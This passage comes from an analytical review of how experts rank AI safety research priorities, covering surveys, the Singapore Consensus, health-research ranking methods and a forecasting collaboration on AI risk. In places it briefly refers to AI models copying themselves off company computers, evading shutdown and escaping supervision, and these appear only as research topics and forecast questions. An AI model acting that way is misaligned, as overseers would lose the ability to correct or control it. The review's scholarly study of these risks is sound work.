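O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and disagreed most about putting safety mechanisms in place. An exception is the analysis of features and circuits, which is a way of studying models, but the experts who rated it still disagreed. The overall pattern makes sense because a good test is useful to people who fear different things, as in the example of the two experts and three projects. Experts can disagree about whether a safety mechanism will work even when they fear the same thing.

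Evidence can also change such judgments quickly. Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks ranked 62nd of the 76 areas with enough ratings, and its five raters were especially divided over whether $10 million would bring progress. Filtering training data is one way to limit that ability, and after a promising experiment it became a leading recommendation of the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

The lowest-ranked topics were mostly theoretical, such as the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Publications have shifted similarly. *Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical group of topics it counted, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while papers on attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The respondents may have recognized which work matters most, or favored the kind of work they and their colleagues were already doing.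 The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favored their own research.

### Who answered, and what the questions assumed

Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% came from machine learning or computer science and 7% from public policy or governance. This mix of backgrounds affected which subjects could appear in the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability, including all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy.

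The survey therefore gives no evidence that experts consider bias less important than biological weapons. The gap also doesn't mean that few people study privacy and fairness. In *Whose Safety?*, about 40% of ethics papers deal with fairness and about 22% with privacy. At NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers deal with privacy. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that surveying so many machine learning academics may have left privacy and fairness underrepresented.

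Even with more fairness researchers, the definition of importance would have put their research at a disadvantage. Someone could be sure that better audits would stop thousands of employers from rejecting qualified women, and still doubt that this would prevent 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. Similarly, someone who considers loss of control implausible has reason to give a low score to even very good research on stopping models from copying themselves out of a company's computers.

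Ranking research by "importance" thus still involves a judgment about risk. The 2026 Delphi study asked for such judgments explicitly, as probabilities for each level of harm. O'Brien and colleagues did not, so a low score could mean that the rater doubts the danger or doubts that the research would help.

The definition of tractability also affects the order. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance, higher than three of the top five. But it scored only 2.75 for tractability and came 44th. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that areas like this need larger, multi-year programs, so a government with $500 million to spend should not simply start at the top of the list.

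They also report that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures, and call this a strong signal for funders. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because respondents gave about ten assessments each, mostly in fields they had chosen to work in. It would be odd if many of them had found nothing there worth funding.

A ranking also covers only the ideas on its list, and respondents suggested 16 research directions that the survey had missed. In an earlier survey, described in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally doubted that existing agendas covered the full range of plausible approaches.

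Researchers who agree on a topic may also disagree about how to study it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about how useful it is to collect data directly from people, for example through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. Researchers from all disciplines agreed that such work is valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated less across disciplines. Two experts could therefore both rank "better evaluations" first while one plans a trial with human users and the other plans to simulate them with AI models.

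The choice can affect the findings. Bo and colleagues cite explainable AI, a field that developed ways for AI systems to explain their output, assuming that explanations would help people make better decisions. Later experiments with people found that explanations could make them rely too much on the AI and decide worse. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and people interested in research with human participants may have been more willing to answer, so the survey is better evidence that disciplines differ than of how much they differ.

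### Two top tens for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked projects in the narrower field of AI security, which covers protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, using AI to defend other software, and containing AI agents that might cause harm. Most of the lead writers worked at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or at RAND, a research organization.

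They began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas and scored the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each of the resulting 68 projects would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts on each. They then calculated cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

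The added 1 stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for expert red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
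| Public collection of security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy came first for importance, and the collection of guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Only the audit protocols were in both top tens on the original scores. Gekker and colleagues then merged some related projects and adjusted the lists. The only areas on both published lists are incident sharing and risk management for AI agents. The audit protocols are missing from the published cost-effectiveness list, even though they had the second-highest score.

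The two lists are compatible. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. A small nonprofit could collect security guidance, for example, but not write a national deterrence strategy. Experts with different resources could therefore choose different projects even if they agreed on every score.

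Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had seen. This makes sense if the most important projects are many times more valuable than merely good ones. It also raises the scores of projects that divide a panel. A project scores 10 if ten experts all give it a 4, but 45 if five give it a 5 and five give it a 1.

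The conversion seems to have put one leading project, the deterrence strategy, ahead of another, permission frameworks. The published figures for the deterrence strategy fit nine ratings (four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2), which average 4.0 before conversion. Those for permission frameworks fit twelve ratings (five 5s, five 4s and two 3s), which average 4.25. Permission frameworks would therefore have ranked higher on the original scale. Gekker and colleagues warn that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. They show disagreement by color in their tables and give the standard deviations in an appendix.

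*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* excludes policy research, as did O'Brien and colleagues. When a panel could score policies alongside technical projects, it ranked first a national policy that treats other states as likely thieves. Chinese and American contributors would have had trouble endorsing that policy together.

Several recommendations could also bring business to Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments and whose researchers helped design the study. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The workshop participants did the scoring, but seven of the 14 came from industry, and the organizers found them through their own professional networks.

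### How health researchers rank research

Health researchers have more experience with this problem. The epidemiologist Igor Rudan led the development of a method for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) in 2005 and 2006. In the first 50 exercises that used it, an average of 48 experts scored 86 research ideas, as Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, reports. The method has four main steps:

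1. The organizers define the context, including the place, the population, the diseases and how soon they want results. They also choose the criteria for a good research idea.
2. They ask experts in the field for ideas, then merge similar ones and remove duplicates.
3. Each expert separately judges every idea against every criterion. "Yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5. Experts leave the answer blank if they don't know enough.
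4. The organizers average the answers for each criterion, then average the criteria to get a priority score from 0 to 100. Funders or members of the public can give some criteria more weight.

The five standard criteria are whether researchers can answer the question ethically, whether the answer could lead to an effective treatment or program, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would reach the most vulnerable people.

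Suppose ten experts judge whether researchers can answer a question about newborn infections. Seven say yes, one says no, one is undecided and one leaves it blank. The score is 7.5 out of 9, or 83%. If the idea scores 70, 65, 40 and 52 on the other criteria, its priority score is 62. Readers can see from the separate scores that experts expect the research to succeed but doubt that it would prevent much disease. O'Brien and colleagues' importance question combines several of these judgments into one number. A separate criterion for who benefits would also have let fairness researchers register what they value.

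Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, tested how many experts the method needs, using the scores 91 people had given to 205 ideas for research on newborn health. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of each size, from 15 to 90 experts, and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's top 20. About two ideas would match by chance.

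A typical sample of 15 experts reproduced 12 of the top 20 ideas. A typical sample of 55 reproduced 15, and adding more experts made little difference. The order of all 205 ideas stabilized with slightly fewer experts, reaching a typical rank correlation of 0.95 at 45 experts, where 1 means an identical order.

By this standard, both AI panels were small. Gekker and colleagues had 14 people scoring importance, slightly fewer than the smallest sample Yoshida and colleagues tested, and O'Brien and colleagues had about five assessments per area. The comparison is rough, because Yoshida and colleagues tested only one exercise and AI research may need more or fewer experts. It still suggests that repeating either AI ranking with different people could produce a noticeably different top ten. A later health exercise, *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, gave a confidence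 interval for each priority score, which would be useful in the AI rankings too.

A stable order can still depend on who takes part. When Yoshida and colleagues split the 91 scorers, researchers and non-researchers shared only 10 of their top 20 ideas, and scorers in high-income countries shared eight with those in low- and middle-income countries. Part of the difference is due to chance, because smaller groups vary more. But Yoshida and colleagues think the country groups probably had different priorities, and adding more experts of the same kind would not remove that difference.

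The deadline also affects how experts rank research. Rudan reports that health exercises with a horizon of about ten years often favored research on delivering existing treatments, while those with horizons of 20 to 30 years gave more priority to new discoveries. O'Brien and colleagues asked what $10 million could achieve in two years, and theory ranked last. Experts may therefore have ranked evaluation above theory partly because they were asked about results by 2027.

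Health research also offers some support for letting people rate only what they know. In experiments that Rudan describes, the average answer from a group of specialists was accurate for factual questions in their own field and entirely inaccurate for questions in an unrelated specialty. But when each area has its own raters, a difference between two areas' scores may only reflect how generous the raters were. A CHNRI exercise reduces this problem by keeping to one field, where most of the experts can judge most of the ideas. AI researchers could run one exercise to rank ways of testing for biological misuse and another to rank ways of auditing hiring tools. The experts who ranked one list would still have no special knowledge of how much money the other list deserves.

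## Which disagreements does the agenda leave out or pass on?

The Singapore Consensus avoids some disagreements by limiting its scope. It turns others into research questions and leaves the resulting decisions to someone else.

### The limits of the subject

Both editions cover technical research and exclude research on AI policy. They also concentrate on general-purpose AI. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they focused "primarily" on it, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly excluded narrow systems such as self-driving cars in 2026.

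This limit separates problems that look the same to the people affected. A chatbot that an employer asks to sort job applications is in scope, but a program built only to score résumés is not, even if both turn away the same qualified women. Many ethics researchers study such single-purpose programs. In the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analyzed, facial recognition and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision came up almost only on the ethics side.

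General-purpose models can discriminate too, so scope does not explain every gap. The body of the 2025 text lists inequality among the effects that field tests should measure, but never mentions discrimination or fairness. The 2026 main report mentions "systematic biases" when it warns against pluralism washing, but proposes no method for reducing them.

Bengio and colleagues do not strictly follow the agenda's limit on policy. They urge governments to prepare for AI-enabled terrorism and recommend designing institutions that penalize unacceptable behavior by AI agents. But neither edition compares laws, such as licensing for powerful models or liability for the harm they do.

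### Who the contributors are

The table below sorts contributors by the first employer given for each in the contributor lists. It groups public research institutes with universities, AI safety institutes with governments, and industry associations with companies.

| Type of employer | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 46 (41%) | 34 (28%) |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | 26 (23%) | 40 (33%) |
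| Governments and international organizations | 21 (19%) | 20 (17%) |
| Companies and industry bodies | 20 (18%) | 21 (18%) |
| Not classified | 0 | 5 (4%) |

Nonprofits overtook universities in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2015 open letter, has seven people on that list, while no company has more than two.

The count is rough. Max Tegmark is listed under MIT in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute in 2026, so he changes rows even though his views haven't changed. Some Chinese and Singaporean bodies could count as either government or research. People's employers are also a poor guide to their opinions, since a safety researcher at OpenAI may agree more with a nonprofit's researchers than with OpenAI's managers.

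Disciplines are harder to count because the lists do not include them, but the leadership is easier to classify. Six of the eight planners in 2025 were computer scientists, and the other two were Tegmark, a physicist, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar. The 14-person steering committee of 2026 had nine computer scientists, Tegmark and Xue again, and one representative each from a regulator, an industry body and a nonprofit. Neither committee included a professor of philosophy, law, economics or sociology.

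Some contributors work on the social effects of AI. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence is on both lists, and the Partnership on AI and Digital Futures Lab joined in 2026. But the organizers wrote on the website for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the document aimed to "demonstrate substantial consensus", so they had little reason to seek out people who reject the agenda.

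### How much risk is too much?

Both editions present carefully defined risk thresholds as something competitors could share. Bengio and colleagues list "agreed risk thresholds" among the needs common to all seven policy areas. They want researchers to work out which test results should serve as warnings and how to turn them into practical limits.

Suppose everyone accepts that releasing a model adds a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills 100,000 people, an average of 10 deaths a year, and that the model would save 50 lives a year by speeding up drug research. Someone who compares expected deaths would release it. Someone else might refuse because one disaster on that scale could overwhelm a country, or because the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Better tests would not change either person's mind.

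Researchers could still inform the choice of thresholds by asking the public what risks it would accept, or by studying how regulators set limits for nuclear power. But most of this would be policy research. The agenda calls for agreed thresholds but leaves out research on who should have a say in them. AI companies currently set many of the thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

### Whose preferences should a system follow?

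Bengio and colleagues kept the 2025 text's description of this disagreement as "fundamentally unsolvable" and its proposal to study voting and similar procedures. The 2025 text suggests borrowing from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

Social choice theory also shows why a procedure does not remove the disagreement. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three ways for a chatbot to handle a disputed political question:

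| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Summarize both sides | Give its best answer | Decline |
| B | Give its best answer | Decline | Summarize both sides |
| C | Decline | Summarize both sides | Give its best answer |

Two groups out of three prefer a summary to an answer, two prefer an answer to declining, and two prefer declining to a summary, so every option loses to another. If the groups first vote between a summary and an answer, the summary wins and then loses to declining. If they first vote between an answer and declining, the answer wins and then loses to the summary. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome. Researchers can describe the strengths and flaws of each voting rule, but people still have to choose one.

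They also have to decide who votes. A company could easily poll its users, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. An AI system may still help decide whether many of them get a job or a loan. Even one user's wishes are hard to follow, because people contradict themselves and change their minds, sometimes under the influence of the system meant to learn what they want.

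According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics and safety researchers engage with each other most directly on this question. About 31% of the papers that either tried to connect the two fields or attacked the other side dealt with moral reasoning in AI, compared with 10% of papers that ignored the other field. The papers that tried to connect the fields typically used a safety method, such as training a model on human feedback, to study whose values it should learn. Those that attacked the other side questioned whether contested values can be combined into one target. The Singapore editions recommend the method, and the 2026 edition also mentions the objection.

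### How much evidence should come before action?

The "evidence dilemma" in both editions, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, comes from the International AI Safety Report. In 2025 the danger of waiting was that society might be unprepared for a risk or even unable to reduce it. In 2026 it was "systematic neglect of certain risks", citing a paper by Stephen Casper, one of the edition's lead writers, and his colleagues. The new wording suggests that some risks may never get attention, but Bengio and colleagues do not say which.

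The recommended research would produce evidence sooner. It includes scenario planning, better reporting by companies, and safety cases, which are structured arguments by developers that their systems are safe. Both editions point out that methods for assessing risks in advance were crucial in earlier debates over smoking and the ozone layer.

But research takes time, and the danger may not wait. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would completely prevent a $50 billion disaster. Experts agree on a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a year of research would tell them for certain. Acting now costs $1 billion. If they wait and the danger is real, the disaster may strike during that year. If the chance of that is 10%, waiting costs $590 million on average:

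10% × (10% × $50 billion + 90% × $1 billion) = $0.59 billion

If the chance is 50%, waiting costs $2.55 billion, and the break-even chance is about 18%. Two experts could therefore agree on how likely the danger is to be real but disagree about whether to study it first, because one expects it sooner.

The calculation also treats everyone's money as one fund, but a developer might pay for the precaution while the public suffers most of the harm from the disaster. Governments have to decide whether developers must show that a model is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous. Research on safety cases would help developers show that a model is safe, but neither edition says whether they should need a safety case before releasing one.

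Some harms pose no dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to prevent them, but that market incentives to do so were too weak. More evidence would have done little to prevent those incidents.

### Should developers release powerful open-weight models?

In 2025 Song and colleagues treated open-weight models mainly as an engineering problem of building safeguards that survive further training. They did not discuss whether developers should publish the most capable models.

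Bengio and colleagues address the dispute over open-weight models more directly. They write that these models spread power more widely, reduce reliance on a few companies and are easier for safety researchers to study, but that anyone can alter them and nobody can supervise their use or recall them. Releasing some models might therefore enable serious misuse even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. A third kind might be dangerous whether developers release them or not.

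This is a fair description of the choice, but it doesn't explain how to tell which kind a particular model is. The proposed research would help with part of that. Before releasing a model, developers could retrain it to do harm and see what it can do, which Bengio and colleagues say is still uncommon. There is no matching test for how much power a closed model would concentrate. Even if there were, someone would still have to decide how much extra misuse is worth accepting to keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

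Bengio and colleagues also call the spread of open-weight models "inevitable" and recommend preparing for it, which makes sense if they are right. But a government that could require testing before publication might not accept that every release is inevitable, and research that assumes the models will spread does little to help people who want such a requirement.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same gap in the wider literature. Researchers who approach openness through safety tend to write about misuse and gradual release, while ethics researchers raise concerns about who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a central disagreement over how much centralized control is justified, and they want technical research that addresses misuse and power together.

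Supporters of open models have also worked on an agenda elsewhere. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting on openness and safety that Columbia University convened. The paper has 20 authors, including staff of Mozilla, Hugging Face, Mistral and EleutherAI, none of which had anyone on the 2025 Singapore list. Only two of the 20, Nouha Dziri and Madhulika Srikumar, contributed to either Singapore edition. Meta, which has published powerful open-weight models, had people at both Singapore meetings, so that side of the dispute had some presence there, though many of its independent advocates were absent.

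### Two fields with few connections

The Singapore meetings could have brought together people who rarely work with each other. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of those chains.

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1% still carried 53%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which may be common in other fields too. A different measure gives better evidence of a divide. In the real data, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other through co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The gap is real but not enormous. The study covers only conference papers, so it misses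 journals, policy work and meetings like the ones in Singapore.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers in each field write about the other. They found that 95.4% of papers did not engage with the other field in depth. Among the rest, 32 confronted it, 59 tried to connect the two fields and 72 fell into what they call "compartmentalized coexistence", where each group states its own priorities and avoids hard questions about how they fit together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that this coexistence can help build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators, but warn that it gives an appearance of unity while problems that belong to both fields go unstudied.

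Their numbers call for some caution. An AI model sorted the papers, and the researchers' judgments at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised their judgments where they found those reasons convincing, so the final figure is not an independent check on the model's sorting.

Most of the Singapore Consensus fits their description of coexistence. Trials of effects on mental health and tests for loss of control appear in the same chapter, but few entries address how the two kinds of work affect each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give an example of a conflict this can miss. Methods for reducing toxic language have made some models biased against marginalized groups. A safety team could count the reduction in toxic language as a success while an ethics team counts the bias as a new harm. Neither Singapore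 edition has a separate entry on conflicts between safeguards.

Work on evaluation comes closer to connecting the two fields. About three-quarters of the papers that engaged with the other field questioned what safety tests can establish, and the share was almost the same in ethics and safety. Both Singapore editions make the validity of tests a priority, which gives the two fields a shared problem to work on.

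Some researchers think the division depends on too narrow an idea of safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that most dealt with practical problems in existing kinds of systems. The largest group studied errors caused by noisy or unusual data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as the prevention of human extinction drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the threat. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation.

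The review found a broad range of work partly because of its search terms. The search covered papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so any paper on robust image classification could qualify, whether or not its authors considered themselves safety researchers. The search did not include "fair" or "bias", and it ended in November 2023, before much of the research on AI agents. The review shows that a broad definition of safety fits a large body of work, but not that most people in the field use that definition.

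The Singapore Consensus already follows part of their advice by borrowing its structure from safety engineering and not requiring contributors to believe in a threat to human existence. *What Is AI Safety?* goes further, arguing that the field should include bias, surveillance and economic harm alongside catastrophes. The Singapore texts include privacy and effects on work, mostly as things to measure, but have almost nothing on bias.

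### The critics and the organizers' reply

Little published criticism addresses the Singapore Consensus directly. Most relevant objections concern the whole field or similar documents. Roytburg and Miller, for example, complain that major international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. They cite the International AI Safety Report, on which the Consensus builds.

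An older objection comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, in a 2023 Science article whose opening is reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate, and noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Both were delegates at the first Singapore conference that December. Neither is on the 2025 or 2026 list. They may have declined or not been invited, but the later conferences went without two people who could have made this case from inside.

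The Edinburgh Futures Institute argues on its blog that AI red-teaming and algorithm auditing came from computer scientists working with social scientists, philosophers and civil society groups. If so, leaving out these collaborators could weaken the technical work too, since the Consensus relies heavily on both methods.

To find gaps, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited ethicists to their workshop on the next edition and set aside time for "overlooked areas". Both editions call for "interdisciplinarity, and inclusion" in studying AI's effects on society, but they rarely name a question that an ethicist or sociologist should answer, so a funder would struggle to turn the call into a grant.

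The organizers mainly reply that they never claimed to cover everything. In 2025 Song and colleagues called technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient". Bengio and colleagues called them "far from sufficient" without strong policies. They added that better tools do little by themselves to distribute benefits fairly or limit the power of AI companies, and that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck.

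This answers critics who think the contributors expect engineers to solve political problems. Excluding policy also has practical advantages. American and Chinese contributors would have found it harder to agree on laws than on tests, and a committee of mostly computer scientists has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

However, the reply does not explain why fairness is missing. Checking whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, and correcting it if it does, is technical research on general-purpose AI, so it would fit the scope of either edition without any discussion of policy.

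The reply also assumes that technical and political questions are easy to separate. An engineer who designs a test for biological misuse has to know what result would count as unacceptable, and a regulator who sets the limit has to know what the test can measure. If they work separately, the engineer may choose a limit just because it is easy to test. Future editions could reduce this problem by stating, next to each research topic, which decision the research cannot settle. Bengio and colleagues partly did this for open-weight models by setting out the trade-offs of release, and contributors could do the same for thresholds without agreeing on where to set them.

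## Can the agreed research settle the dispute about risks?

People who disagree about AI risk may support the same research partly because they hope it will end their argument. Suppose one contributor to an agenda thinks loss of control is nearly impossible, another thinks it is likely, and both support better tests. If the tests keep showing that AI models accept correction even when they detect no monitoring, the second contributor should worry less. If the tests show models escaping supervision, the first should worry more. Either result would bring their views of the risk closer together, so their incompletely theorized agreement would be temporary.

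The 2025 Singapore Consensus expressed the hope that research on loss of control could settle the dispute about that risk, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* no longer does. The idea is attractive because neither side has to concede anything in advance, and the research is useful even if it persuades nobody. But it can settle the dispute only if both sides accept the same results as evidence and give them similar weight.

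### What the results would have to do

Bayes' rule describes how a consistent person changes an estimate given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%. Researchers then find an AI model that copies itself to other computers and evades attempts to shut it down. Both people agree that this finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. This factor of 10 is called the likelihood ratio, and both people multiply their odds of catastrophe by it. They multiply by 10 again for each further independent finding of the same strength, and divide by 10 for a reassuring result of equal strength.

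| Evidence | Skeptic | Worried expert | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| One alarming result | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| Two alarming results | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| Three alarming results | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| Four alarming results | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |
| One reassuring result only | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |

Although the worried expert and the skeptic interpret every result in the same way, the first alarming result triples the gap between them. They come close to agreeing only after four alarming results. By then, both think a catastrophe is very likely, and there may be little time left to prevent it. A single reassuring result, however, closes most of the gap. When experts start this far apart, research can bring them together much faster by reassuring the worried one than by alarming the skeptic.

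The table also assumes the best case for the hopeful argument. If the skeptic thinks laboratory behavior reveals nothing about ordinary use, the skeptic's likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.1% after any number of experiments. The two estimates might even move in opposite directions if one person sees a model caught escaping as a sign of danger and the other sees it as proof that testing works.

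### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The most direct test of whether such people can converge was an adversarial collaboration with 22 participants, in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organized it in April and May 2023, after running a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-range forecasts) failed to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction. The institute did so because some readers suspected that the two groups had not engaged with each other enough in the tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the collaboration's results.

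The institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested some of them. The participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

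The skeptics and the concerned participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

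Little of even that small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than those three had expected. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well, since each side could summarize the other's main arguments almost as the other side would.

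#### Which answers would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger dispute. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, the participants estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe. The table gives group medians for four of these events, with the skeptics' figure first. The last column shows the expected change in the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant once the answer, yes or no, is known.

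| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | Narrows by 5.4% |
| The computing needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% / 15% | 0.3% / 32% | Narrows by 1.4% |
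| Experts find a theoretical solution to the problem of alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.1% / 2% | Widens by 2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 6% | Widens by 10.3% |

The first row supports the Singapore agenda's decision to prioritize tests of dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. For 49 pairs, some version of the question in that row would do more than any other to reduce their disagreement by 2030. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

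The effect is still small, as one pair shows. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30.3. If they did not, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives the alarming result a 22% chance, so the average gap afterward is:

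22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2 = about 21.6 points

That is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. Blake and Yael both accept the finding as evidence, but Yael would multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 1.5 and Blake by 1.1. As in the earlier calculation, only the reassuring answer would bring them closer.

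Other participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some of the concerned group thought it would leave less time to prepare. Others thought it would be mildly reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the danger early. One skeptic pointed out that a model might pass the test "only barely". The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown, but the answer here would be "yes" only if evaluators concluded that leading models can do all three things outside the laboratory.

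The last two rows of the table support the hopeful argument less. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2%, which would nearly end the dispute. But both groups thought a solution by 2030 was unlikely, and without one, concerned participants would become slightly more worried while most skeptics would keep their estimates. So research that experts agree to fund can widen their disagreement if it fails. Trust also matters a lot, since most of the skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts at all if those researchers changed their minds.

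#### How much the experiment can show

These figures describe how people expected to react, and real results might change their views more than they expected. The skeptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to change. A consistent person's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% cannot expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The study did not cover how participants would react to several surprising events together, and it was far too small to represent AI experts.

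A single question could settle a large disagreement about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair who agree that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. One puts the chance of that growth at 1% and the other at 44%, so a single economic statistic would settle almost all of their disagreement. But in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute plausibly suggests that any one question is unlikely to resolve a large disagreement, because otherwise people would already disagree less. The participants in the collaboration spent eight weeks looking for such a question about AI and did not find one.

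Part of the reason is that they disagreed about events long after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the skeptics saw a 30% chance. A test of an AI model in 2028 can show what that model does, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the danger is 20 years away or 400.

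### Has expert opinion moved since then?

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a panel that regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts. Their professions explain little of this disagreement. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy.

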